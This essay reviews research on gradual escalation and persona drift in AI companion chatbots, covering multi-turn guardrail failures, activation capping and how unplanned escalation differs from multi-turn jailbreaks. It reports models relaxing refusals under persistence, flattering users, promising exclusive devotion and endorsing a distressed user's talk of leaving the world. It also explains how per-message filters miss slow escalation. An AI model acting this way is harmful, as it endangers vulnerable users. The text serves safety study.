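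A precedent works differently, because it makes the next step seem to follow from what the character has already done. Maren has praised the duel and called Daniel another Osric, so telling the user to back down would be out of character. In Chen and Hiniker's study, a companion openly appealed to a precedent when it defended its sexual remarks by pointing to the stage of the relationship.

However, an early refusal doesn't always protect the rest of a conversation, because a model doesn't always follow its own precedents. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn". A user's persistence may explain this better than the model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier replies.

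A model can also accept the fiction without accepting everything in it. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user asked for a scene in a novel in which someone makes a deceptive phone call about polling places. The model helped with the scene but left out the caller's script, explaining that the script would work just as well outside the story. This approach is sensible for instructions but harder to apply to encouragement. Maren's last reply contains no script or method to leave out, and it is dangerous because of what the user has come to believe about Daniel.

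### Small steps

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines the kind of failure that the fourth premise describes. A message-level filter gives each turn a risk score, *g*, and acts if the score reaches a limit, τ. In this failure, the conversation as a whole breaks the rules, but every turn scores below τ. A second score, *G*, which also takes earlier turns into account, reaches its own limit, θ.

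The condition on *G* excludes dangers that don't appear in the conversation, such as what Sewell Setzer wrote only in his journal. But a score that flagged every conversation would satisfy the condition, so the condition should also require *G* not to flag harmless ones.

The definition also depends on how good the filter is. Weilnhammer and colleagues write that harm of this kind is "largely invisible" to filters that check one response at a time, but their results suggest that a good judge can detect much of it. In SIM-VAIL, a conversation's average turn score correlated at 0.87 with its overall score, although the judge scoring each turn couldn't see the earlier ones.

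That judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is much more capable than the small classifiers many services use. The correlation could also be high because both judges recognised the worst chatbots, even if the turn-by-turn judge missed some of the most dangerous replies. But even when a conversation escalates in small steps, a good message-level check should flag it once the content becomes openly severe, though that may be late.

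### A worked example

Suppose a reliable judge could score severity from 0 to 10, and a conversation's score starts at 0.5 on turn 1 and rises by 0.5 each turn.

A check that reacts only when the severity score jumps by more than 2 points from one turn to the next never fires in a conversation that climbs gradually to 10 at turn 20. A check with a fixed limit of 7 fires at turn 14, after the user has had 13 turns of increasingly severe content, the last of which scored 6.5.

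Comparing each turn with the one five turns earlier would detect the rise at turn 6, when the score has gone from 0.5 to 3. This is a simple form of conversation-level monitoring, which judges the course of a conversation instead of a single message. But the score would also rise in a war story as it builds up to a battle, so acting on this comparison would interrupt many stories that were developing as the user wanted.

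The example favors the fixed limit because it assumes every score is right, but in practice a filter often has to score coded or ambiguous messages. The next table gives invented scores for four turns of the conversation with Maren.

| Turn | What happens | Score without context | Score with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Maren narrates the duel with Osric | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | The user names Daniel, and Maren compares him to Osric | 1 | 4 |
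| 7 | The user says that he and Daniel will be alone in the office | 1 | 7 |
| 8 | Maren says that he already knows how to finish it | 2 | 9 |

A fixed limit of 7 stops the duel and lets everything else through. Any limit low enough to stop turn 8 also stops the duel, so the filter needs different information to tell the two apart.

The same problem arises in chat between people. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) examines messages between players on an online gaming platform, where the same line can be friendly or part of an adult's attempt to groom a child. The researchers therefore grouped the messages into conversations of 50 lines. They chose that length partly because language models tend to make poor use of information in the middle of a long text, which suggests giving a model the whole history won't solve the problem by itself.

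Harmless fantasy violence is easy to flag because it is usually explicit. The moderation categories that Deng and colleagues used count any depiction of violence, graphic or not. Simple word lists also flag harmless text, so Zeng and colleagues added a rule to stop their list of phrases from flagging pasted books, fiction and code in long messages. The rule removed 21.5% of the flags for sexual content and 24.9% of those for threats.

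A company also has to decide what to check and what to do after a flag. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) describes the main options. The company can check the user's message, the model's reply or both, and it can either block a flagged turn or try to rescue it. Rescuing a duel by rewriting it may be less annoying than blocking it, but it still spoils a harmless scene. Neither blocking nor rescuing helps with turn 8 if the filter has let it through.

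### More turns, more chances to fail

In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). But even if the safeguards never weakened, long conversations would contain more failures than short ones, because every reply is another chance for a safeguard to fail.

If each reply has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, whatever came before it, the chance of at least one harmful reply in *n* turns is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. That is about 5% after 10 turns, 22% after 50 and 63% after 200. The total risk rises with the number of turns even though later replies are no more likely to be harmful than the first.

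This rival explanation matters because the remedy would be different. If the harmful replies are random and obvious, a message-level filter that catches 90% of them cuts the risk over 200 turns from 63% to about 10%. If they result from gradual escalation, the filter may fail to recognise the ones that matter most.

Some results look hard to explain by chance alone. If Fable 5.1 failed on 0.7% of replies about self-harm, as it did with single messages, a conversation would have to last about 73 turns before its chance of passing fell to 60%. If Anthropic's test conversations were much shorter, something other than the number of turns must have contributed. It could be escalation, but it could also be the stricter grading or the simulated users' tactics.

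A badly built dataset can make a conversation's length look like a sign of danger. Mishra and colleagues point out that in CoSafe, a collection of 1,800 conversations, all the gradual attacks have three user messages and all the rest have one. A program that only counted messages would separate the two groups perfectly. A monitor trained on this collection might learn only to flag longer conversations.

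To separate the explanations, a researcher should first calculate what share of the conversations that have gone well so far fail at the next turn. If this share stays level from turn to turn, the extra chances to fail in a longer conversation are enough to explain the failures. If it rises, something is making the later replies riskier.

The failure rate at each turn has to be measured in repeated conversations with the same character and model, because an average over many characters or models can mislead. Suppose half of the characters have a 10% chance of failing on each turn and the other half have a 0.1% chance. The average failure rate starts at about 5%. By turn 31, most conversations with the first group have already failed, so the rate among the remaining conversations is about 0.5%, although no character has changed. Liao and colleagues pooled ten models in their tests for CompanionSafe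 and found that the rate of first failures fell, but this doesn't rule out a rising risk within each model.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1%, a researcher would need roughly 4,700 replies from early turns and as many from late ones, even if the replies were independent. The donated Character.AI sessions contain enough messages overall, but they average about 50 turns, so they may have too few messages from turn 150 onwards.

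Even a rising rate wouldn't show why the risk rose, since users may write riskier messages as they become more comfortable. An experiment could settle this by taking one user message from late in a conversation and giving it to the same character in three ways:

- with the real conversation before it;
- with a harmless conversation of the same length before it;
- with nothing before it.

If the message gets more harmful replies after the real conversation than after the harmless one, the real conversation's content is weakening the model's limits. If it gets more after either conversation than with no conversation, length accounts for some of the increase. If the number is the same in all three cases, the earlier turns have no effect on this message, and the risk comes from the message itself or from the number of chances for a harmful reply. The judge would have to read the real conversation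 when grading all three sets of replies, or it might miss the danger in a coded reply.

### What the product adds

Memory can carry an escalated relationship into the next session. After the conversation with Maren, an app might save the note "The user and Maren agree that Daniel deserves what happened to Osric." The next conversation then starts from that judgement. The note leaves out how gradually they reached it and any doubts the user had. A check that measures change only within a session would miss the escalation, because the character is severe from the first turn and hardly changes after that.

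*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes a similar risk in AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. An agent may store a passing remark in its memory and later treat it as established knowledge. The paper argues from other people's experiments, few of which involve companions. In the Australian study, where characters had long-term memory, flagged violence and harassment fell over the week. So memory doesn't always lead to escalation, though a week of short chats may have been too brief to show its effect.

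Regenerating replies can cause escalation even if the model has no tendency to escalate. Many companion apps let users regenerate a reply and keep the version they prefer. Suppose each version is equally likely to lower the severity by 0.5, leave it unchanged or raise it by 0.5. A user who always accepts the first version sees no change on average.

Severity tends to rise when a user generates three versions each turn and keeps the most intense one. At least one of the three raises the severity 19 times out of 27, and all three lower it only once in 27. Severity therefore rises on average by 0.5 × (19 − 1)/27, or about 0.33 points per turn, which adds up to 6 points over 18 turns.

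A role-play can escalate when a user regenerates replies and keeps the more intense ones, even if nobody asks for severe content and the model's replies are balanced throughout. The user may think of this as picking the more exciting line. Users won't always choose the most intense version, and some will regenerate a reply to get away from an unwanted advance, which makes the role-play less intense. A log of only the chosen replies would make the character look much more aggressive than the model is, so researchers need the discarded versions too.

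Training may add to the pressure. Developers commonly reward a model for replies that people prefer, and Anthropic includes such preferences in training Claude. A refusal mid-scene is likely to disappoint the user, as it did some participants in the Australian study. If a companion company trained its model on users' mood ratings, the model would probably learn to refuse less often.

Anthropic gives some evidence that training a model for warmth makes it less likely to correct course after sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. It had three models continue older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 corrected course in 37% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Opus 4.5 in 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, which users sometimes found excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus. It thinks these choices explain much of the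 difference.

The rates probably make the models look worse than they are, because Anthropic hadn't selected conversations in which the earlier replies were bad, and some may have needed no correction. Still, Opus 4.5 was the best of the tested models at recovering from badly handled conversations about suicide and the worst at recovering from possible flattery. A companion that slowly becomes more admiring and possessive may be closer to the flattery case.

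Companies have a commercial reason to accept that downside. The Decoder argues that emotional attachment to a chatbot can make people use it more, and that OpenAI has to balance this against their safety. This account of the incentive is plausible, but it isn't evidence that any company has trained a companion to escalate. A fair test would compare two versions of the same model playing the same characters, with only one version trained to increase time spent in the app.

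### Foot in the door

A small request can lead people to accept a larger one. In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser had a caller ask Californian housewives a few questions about household soaps. Three days later the caller asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards. About 53% of the women who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received only the large request. Later experiments have generally found smaller effects.

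The comparison with a chatbot is useful but inexact, because the caller asked openly for the large favour, whereas in gradual escalation nobody asks outright for the content finally reached. Freedman and Fraser suggested that agreeing once changes how people see themselves. A model's earlier replies can affect its next one whether or not it has a self-image, because they are in its input. A new conversation doesn't include them unless the app has saved them to memory.

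The research may apply more directly to the user. One participant in Chen and Hiniker's study agreed to be her chatbot's "human partner", and may then have found the next intimate request harder to turn down. Starting a new chat would remove that exchange from the model's input, but she would still remember agreeing.

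## Measurements of persona drift inside models

When a developer has published a model's files, researchers can measure what happens inside the model as it writes a reply. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used such measurements to study persona drift, a model's gradual departure during a conversation from the character that its training or instructions gave it. The study used Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. It measured drift from each model's default assistant character, whereas a companion persona is a different character from the start.

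### From characters to directions

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token (a word or part of a word) is represented by a long list of numbers called its activation. These numbers work like coordinates, so subtracting one average activation from another gives a direction. If a model's replies as a pirate differ consistently from its ordinary replies, there is a direction from the ordinary replies to the pirate ones.

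Lu and colleagues found the direction they wanted in five steps:

1. They drew up 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and consultant, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write five instructions for playing each one. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters would answer differently.
2. Each model answered every question under every instruction, which gave 1,200 replies per role.
3. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each reply played the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers dropped the replies that didn't play it.
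4. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in the remaining replies, which gave a single list of numbers for the role. They did the same for replies in which the model answered as itself.
5. They subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the average for the default assistant. The result is the Assistant Axis.

Any two groups of replies would produce some direction, so the subtraction alone doesn't show that this one matters. Better evidence comes from an analysis that looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, evaluators and consultants were toward one end of that direction, and characters such as bards and ghosts were toward the other. The default assistant was only 3% of the full range from the consultants' end. The roles therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant.

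The researchers also found that changing activations along the axis while a model was writing, a technique called steering, changed the model's behaviour. Qwen, told to act as an economist, normally said that Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the assistant, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo. Steering further in that direction often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering toward the assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a villain.

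The researchers place a reply on the axis by averaging its activations and projecting the average onto the axis. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the axis, scaled to a length of 1, is (0.6, 0.8), a reply with an average activation of (5, 10) has a position of 5 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 11. A reply with an average of (5, 0) has a position of 3, which is further from the assistant. Positions can be compared only within the same model and layer.

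### Which conversations drifted

Lu and colleagues tested four types of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical talk about AI. For each type, they wrote five user profiles and generated 20 topics per profile, giving 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They repeated the set with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the simulated user. The model being tested had no instructions on how to behave.

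Coding and writing conversations mostly stayed near the assistant persona, while conversations on the other two subjects moved away from it in all three models. Llama moved furthest in conversations about AI, and Gemma drifted somewhat in writing tasks, probably because some users asked for a particular literary voice. The messages that led to the least assistant-like replies included vulnerable personal disclosures and demands that a model describe its own experience.

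These results probably overstate how much drift an ordinary user would see. The simulated users were told to evoke "interesting persona behavior", and some conversations started further from the assistant instead of moving there gradually. But the conversations were also short, at 15 turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports persona drift in coding sessions that ran for thousands of steps, across 23 models from ten organisations, although the amount varied and one model hardly changed. This doesn't directly conflict with the results from Lu and colleagues, who measured activations, because *ContextEcho* tested how the models answered. But coding may keep a model near the assistant only for a while.

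The most serious case involved Llama and a simulated user in distress who was becoming attached to it. Llama was cautious at first and described its purpose as giving help and information. Later it wrote that it had never interacted with anyone like this user. Its position moved slowly away from the assistant persona as the user withdrew from other people. When the user spoke of leaving the world behind, Llama failed to recognise an emergency and endorsed the idea as an escape from suffering.

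This conversation fits the definition of gradual escalation in most respects. The user had not asked to be encouraged toward suicide, and the model would probably have responded differently to an open statement of intent at the start. The user's words were indirect, as in Sewell Setzer's last messages. But a program played the user, and one conversation can't show that the drift caused the reply. Lu and colleagues distinguish cases like this from single-prompt jailbreaks and from cases where users escalate slowly on purpose.

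In a similar conversation with a user who was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience, Qwen promised to be with the user forever and supported a plan to live off-grid. This is closer to what an AI companion might do, since much of the reply would sound like devotion in a romance.

### Position and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues tested whether position affects safety by having the models answer an unrelated question in character and then asking them something harmful. They combined the 275 roles with ten opening questions and paired each of the 2,750 openings with 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the model gave a harmful answer next, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52.

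Squaring those figures shows that position accounts for only about 15 to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Harm rarely followed replies at the assistant end, but it didn't always follow replies at the other end. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. Distance from the assistant seems to make harm possible without determining whether a character is dangerous.

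In this experiment, a role instruction moved the model far from the assistant persona immediately, so the result doesn't show that gradual drift makes a model more harmful. Companion apps also assign a character before the conversation begins, and in this respect the experiment resembles companion use more than the drift conversations do. A companion may be easier to lead into harmful content from its first reply.

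### The latest message and what came before

If the effects of earlier replies accumulated, a model might keep moving away from the assistant persona even when the user's messages stayed the same. To measure how well the content of the latest user message predicted the next reply's position, Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 messages per model into lists of numbers that represent meaning and fitted a regression. The latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply.

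The researchers conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on where the model was before. This complicates the idea that drift, once begun, continues on its own. If they are right, a user who moves from a painful disclosure to a request for a recipe should get a fairly ordinary assistant's reply.

Another of their conversations suggests that a change in what the user asks can undo some of the drift. They told Qwen to play a broker of illegal information, and it answered unethical requests while its internal position was far outside the assistant's usual range. After several practical questions and requests for explanations, its position returned to normal. When they then asked about a forged passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered earlier harmful questions.

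However, the regression is weaker evidence against accumulation than it looks. It didn't include the model's previous position, so it can't show how much that position would have added to the prediction. It also combined all four subjects. Messages about Python and grief differ greatly, so some of the high R² may come from differences between subjects, and a model could still drift during the grief conversation.

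The 10% figure doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose position depends only on the latest message, which explains 65% of its variation, and the rest is random. A change in position then depends on two messages, the latest and the one before it, but the regression has only the latest. If ρ is the correlation between the effects of neighbouring messages, the share of the change that the latest message explains is

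R² = 0.65(1 − ρ)² / [2 × 0.65(1 − ρ) + 2 × 0.35].

With ρ = 0.55, this is about 0.10, so a model with no momentum could produce the published result if neighbouring messages were moderately alike. A model with some momentum might also produce it, because the user's messages would drift along with the model.

In a real conversation, the user's next message depends partly on the chatbot's last reply. A devoted reply may lead to a more intimate message, which then moves the model further. Escalation can therefore build up through the user's messages even if the model's own position has little lasting effect. SIM-VAIL's branching experiment is consistent with this, since changing the user's message affected the next reply more than changing the chatbot's earlier reply did.

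A researcher could separate these influences by giving a model the same message after different histories and measuring the position of each reply. This would still miss some harmful replies, because a model can give one without its position changing. For example, Maren could remain as scornful and theatrical as she was in the tavern while the target of her advice changed from Osric to Daniel.

### Activation capping

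Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift with activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis. When an activation falls below the minimum, the software moves it back up. The formula is

h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0),

where h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to a length of 1, h·v is the activation's position and τ is the minimum.

With the axis from the earlier example, (0.6, 0.8), and τ set to 8, the activation (5, 0) has a position of 3, so min(3 − 8, 0) is −5. Subtracting −5 times the axis adds (3, 4) and gives (8, 4), which has a position of 8. The activation (5, 10) has a position of 11, so min(11 − 8, 0) is 0 and the activation doesn't change. The correction doesn't change anything at right angles to the axis, including most information about the subject of the conversation.

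The researchers applied the cap to every token, in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They did not report a capping result for Gemma. They set the minimum at the 25th percentile of positions in a large set of replies, many of them in character, and report that the assistant's average reply falls near the same point. This is puzzling because the assistant sits at the far end of the axis, so most in-character replies should fall below its average. They may have counted percentiles from the assistant's end. Anyone who copies the method would need to check, because the direction of counting determines how many ordinary replies the cap changes.

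With the best settings, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. It didn't reduce overall performance on tests of following instructions, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is a large effect for such a simple change, but it doesn't make the model safe. Before capping, these prompts succeeded 65 to 89% of the time across the three models. A 60% cut would leave about 26 to 35%, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% when the same harmful questions were asked without a character.

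The researchers also used these prompts to choose the settings, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts. As a further check, they replayed the drift conversations with the same user messages and the cap in place. Llama's replies now suggested contact with other people and identified the suicidal messages as signs of serious distress. Qwen's replies no longer promised exclusive companionship. Keeping the user's messages fixed isolates the cap's effect, although a real user would have reacted to the calmer replies. Lu and colleagues say that the capped replies were not necessarily the best response to someone at risk.

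A companion company can use this method only if it has access to the model's activations. It can get that access by running an open model on its own computers, but normally not when it rents a closed model from another developer.

### Later tests of the axis

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (November 2026), Yoo, Rozen and Harris rebuilt the axis in Qwen 3 32B with only 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English version pointed in almost the same direction as the original, with a similarity of 0.964, where 1 means an identical direction. Two of their English runs agreed about as closely (0.969). This shows the axis doesn't depend much on the exact list of roles.

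Yoo and colleagues also replicated the steering result. Across nine languages, Qwen gave clear help with 51.1% of harmful requests when a prompt told it to play an amoral character. Strong steering toward the assistant reduced this to 22.9%. They worked mainly with Qwen but also reported results for the other two original models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The cap did not transfer well to other languages. Yoo and colleagues measured Qwen's default state in 30 languages besides English, and in all of them it fell below the minimum calibrated in English, so the cap would have altered ordinary replies. The axis also varied by language. Its similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Nobody had checked the translated prompts by hand, though two separate runs in Swahili agreed fairly well with each other (0.886).

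Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, examined role-play in more detail using sparse autoencoders, programs that break activations into simpler components called features. They studied Gemma 3 4B, a small model, as its default assistant and as four characters: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. The characters kept many of the assistant's features. One feature that makes the model validate a user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of each character's replies.

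The characters also had features that the assistant normally lacked. Danilov and colleagues call this state "Immersive Simulation Mode", in which the model writes as the character instead of describing how it would play the character. Suppressing these features restored the assistant's ordinary style.

A small pilot consisted of 12 emotional and 12 neutral conversations, each ten turns long, with each of two models, Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model had a character to play. In the emotional conversations, Gemma entered the immersive state immediately, while Llama started at zero and reached its usual role-play level by the fourth turn. Neither entered it in the neutral conversations. The Llama result is a good example of drift inside a model, but the state didn't always make replies worse. In three of the emotional conversations, Llama continued to refuse on safety grounds.

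This suggests a different explanation for some companion failures. A companion may be immersed in its character and still have the assistant's habit of validating whatever the user feels. This could be risky when a story becomes personal, because the character warmly agrees with dramatic ideas from the fiction. Danilov and colleagues did not test this, and their characters were much milder than Maren.

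Research on what chatbots write can't confirm an explanation based on changes inside the model. Singh and colleagues present CoMPASS as an application of persona drift to emotional attachment, but they scored only the text of the replies, so Gemini's rising scores don't show that its activations moved along an assistant axis.

### Characters that fade

A companion character can drift further from the assistant, or it can lose its personality and become more like the assistant. Both count as persona drift because both depart from the character the app assigned, but the second could make the conversation safer.

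In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) found that characters faded over long conversations. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 turns per conversation. They added test questions at ten points to measure how the model's responses changed. The characters became less consistent in style and knowledge, and their measured personality traits moved toward those of the same model with no character. The fading was stronger when the user asked for practical help than when they asked the character about itself.

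At the start of a conversation, models with a character answered harmful questions more often than models without one. As the conversation went on, they refused more of these questions and became more like the plain models. In conversations about the character, they also refused more harmless questions. Longer conversations therefore made the models safer in one respect, the opposite of gradual escalation.

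But the experiment left out the ways companion users usually escalate. The user's lines came from a fixed list, so they never responded to what Lestat said. Each harmful question was also blunt and unrelated to the conversation, so it resembled the examples in single-turn safety training. A character could become better at refusing such questions and still go along with a romance that escalates into threats.

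Companion users also have reasons to stop a character from fading. A user who regenerates every reply that sounds like an assistant keeps those replies out of the model's input. Luz de Araujo and colleagues didn't include such a user, but characters faded in their experiments even though the description stayed in the system message, the privileged instruction that precedes the conversation. Sending the description with every message therefore isn't enough to prevent fading.

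Removing the persona from the system message may make it fade more. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes AI agents that returned to their default identity after this happened, even though the persona was still in the conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) discusses one likely reason personas fade in general, which is that an opening instruction has less influence as the text after it grows. Flattery of the user may add to the problem.

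A character that drifts back toward the model's default can become warmer rather than more distant. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), characters instructed to be cold became warmer and more human-like over 100 turns in all three models tested. Sarcastic characters became less hostile. A companion that began as a reserved detective could become more affectionate as it drifts toward the default, and some users would find it harder to leave.

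### Attractor states

An attractor is a state that a system settles into from many different starting points. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (June 2026), Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in long conversations by having models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model.

Lu and colleagues measured activations, while another study measured the meaning and style of the text. When copies of the same model debated each other, the debates started out similar across models, then diverged toward a meaning and style characteristic of each model, whatever the topic. The same pattern appeared when the copies had no side to argue, so it didn't depend on the debate roles.

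When two different models debated, each usually ended partway between its own region and its partner's. Ko and Geiping measured this pull on a scale where 0 means a model ended where it would have after debating a copy of itself, and 1 means it reached its partner's position. Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67. Models paired with Claude Haiku also commented more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku tends to do. Much of the movement, though, was in directions other than toward the partner's position.

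If companions behave similarly, the same character could develop differently on two models. An easily influenced model would mostly follow the user, while a resistant one would gradually bring its own habits into the role. This would help explain why the models in CoMPASS responded so differently to the same pressure. But people don't write like a second chatbot, and none of the debaters had a companion persona. The experiment also shows where conversations were after 20 turns, but not whether they would return there if disturbed.

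Ko and Geiping's result fits *Persistent Personas?*, in which characters became more like the plain model over time. Llama's conversation with the distressed user fits less well because Llama moved away from its default. The user's influence may have been stronger than the model's own tendencies. An attractor that depends on the partner gives only limited protection to someone whose messages keep pushing the character in a dangerous direction.

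### Capping a companion persona

Suppose Maren's position is 3 both when she narrates the duel and when she tells the user he already knows how to finish it. A cap with a minimum of 8 would move both replies by the same amount. That might make the second reply safer, but it might also spoil the duel. Position alone doesn't distinguish harmless drama from a threat to a real person, and a message-level filter has a similar problem.

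Capping may harm the character less than this suggests. When Lu and colleagues capped Qwen in the information-broker conversation, it still took on the role, but it refused the harmful requests or offered legal alternatives. A capped companion might likewise keep its name and voice. But none of the four performance tests measured fiction or role-play, so a user could notice a loss that the tests missed.

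A developer could instead set the minimum from the character's opening replies, so that the cap would act only when the character moved away from its usual position. This would suit a gentle companion better than Lu and colleagues' setting. But it would do nothing about a character that was cruel from its first message, and it could miss one that became crueller without moving further from the assistant. Earlier research found directions for individual traits such as sycophancy, so a developer could measure flattery or hostility separately.

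A fair test would give an open model a companion persona and run the same kinds of long conversation with no cap, the standard cap, and a cap fitted to the character. Readers who didn't know which cap, if any, had been used could then judge how dangerous the replies were and how well the model had stayed in character.

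## How unplanned escalation differs from a deliberate multi-turn jailbreak

Activation capping reduced harmful answers to prompts that people had written to elicit them, and it also improved replies to simulated users who seemed only to want someone to talk to. Because the same fix helped in both cases, an attack on a model and a conversation that goes wrong by itself might be the same problem.

A deliberate multi-turn jailbreak is a planned attempt, spread over several messages, to obtain content that a model would refuse to provide if asked directly. These attempts often move in small steps, so their individual messages can look much like those in unplanned escalation. The table shows how the two usually differ.

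| | Deliberate multi-turn jailbreak | Unplanned escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal beforehand | Specific content | None, or something else, such as company |
| Who leads | The user | The user, the persona or both |
| Who is harmed | Usually other people, if anyone | Usually the user |
| What counts as success | The model gives the content | Nothing |
| Transcript | New attempts after refusals | Smooth continuation by both sides |
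| Length | Often a few turns, ending at the goal | Up to months, with no natural end |

A conversation is a jailbreak because the user has a specific goal, and the other differences mostly follow from that. The user has to keep steering toward the goal. When the user has no such goal, the character can lead, as the *Star Wars* character did when it suggested that a supposed 13-year-old stop taking her medication.

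Someone who extracts dangerous instructions gets what they wanted, and any harm usually falls on other people. In companion role-play the user is usually the one at risk, though Maren's last reply also endangers Daniel.

Researchers can score a jailbreak as a success or a failure, but this scoring doesn't suit conversations with companions. In CompanionSafe, Liao and colleagues use "attack success rate", a term from jailbreak research, to mean the share of conversations in which a companion behaved harmfully. But when a lonely user ends up with a character that belittles them, nobody has succeeded at anything. A better measure would record how severe the content became and whether the user wanted it.

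A transcript does not always show whether escalation was deliberate. A skilled attacker may avoid refusals altogether, and in about a fifth of the Replika complaints the user objected and the character tried again, a reversal of the usual roles.

Conversation length is also a rough way to tell the two apart. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) reports that automated multi-turn attacks succeed on most tasks in fewer than five turns and generally stop once they reach their goal. Sewell Setzer's conversations, by contrast, continued for about ten months.

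### Three sources of drift

Lu and colleagues looked closely at individual conversations in which a person or a model imitated a user. They found three common sources of persona drift:

- a single jailbreak prompt that asks for bad behaviour;
- slow escalation by the user over a long conversation;
- a conversation that goes wrong because of its content.

They are most concerned about conversations that go wrong because of their content, since these expose users to unsafe behaviour they weren't looking for.

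A jailbreak prompt is plainly deliberate, but slow escalation by the user can be harder to classify. In one conversation, a user came to believe they were developing a new theory of AI consciousness. Qwen hedged at first, but the user kept rejecting its caution. When the user mentioned their family was worried, Qwen replied that the user was "touching the edges of something real".

This user escalated slowly and pushed back against cautious answers, as an attacker might. But the user was not trying to extract forbidden content and was the person most likely to be harmed. Classifying conversations by who pushes would group this user with attackers, so it is better to classify them by the user's goal.

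### A fixed path and a targeted one

*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of pressure on chatbots giving mental health support. GPT-5.2 played 50 patients, who talked to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 for up to 20 turns.

In one condition, the patient followed a path written in advance, moving from everyday worries to demands that tested the chatbot's limits, regardless of its replies. In the other, a planning step used each reply to target the next message at any weakness in it. A conversation ended when the chatbot first crossed a boundary, for example by promising that nothing could go wrong or presenting itself as the patient's only support.

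The chatbots crossed a boundary about equally often on the fixed path and under pressure targeted at their weaknesses. Under targeted pressure, they did so in about half as many turns, at turn 4.64 on average compared with turn 9.21.

This suggests that a user doesn't need an attacker's skill to reach a harmful reply, only more time. However, the rates may be similar partly because of the test's length. If most conversations failed within 20 turns, the two rates could not differ much. Many failures were also mild compared with encouraging self-harm; the most common was an unjustified promise or guarantee.

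Neither condition was really unplanned. The patient on the fixed path had a tactical plan for 20 turns and did not react to what the chatbot wrote, whereas a real user has no such plan and does react.

### Persistence over fifty replies

Salmani and Lewis ran a much longer test, in which a simulated user kept pursuing one harmful goal, either specialised medical advice that should come from a professional or dangerous information about weapons. They used three models that anyone can download: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. Each model played both the assistant and the user, so neither side was more capable than the other. A separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

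The researchers first explored short conversations exhaustively. The model wrote two versions of every message, on both sides, until each branch contained six replies by the assistant. They repeated this ten times for each model and goal. Following every branch would have been impossible in longer conversations, so they then sampled 2,500 single-path conversations for each model and goal and continued each to the assistant's 51st reply. (The paper counts individual messages, so it calls this point depth 101.)

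The table shows the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe. The figures for the sixth reply come from the short conversations, and those for the 51st come from the long ones.

| Model | Goal | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
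| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Averaged over the six rows, the share of safe replies fell from 96% to 49% by the sixth reply and to 31% by the 51st. A test that stopped after six replies would have measured most of this decline but missed the rest.

This design avoids two problems with the tests described earlier. The conversations continued after the first unsafe reply, so early stopping didn't distort the later figures. The researchers also measured the share of replies that were unsafe at each point, rather than the share of conversations with any failure, so the decline isn't just due to more chances to fail.

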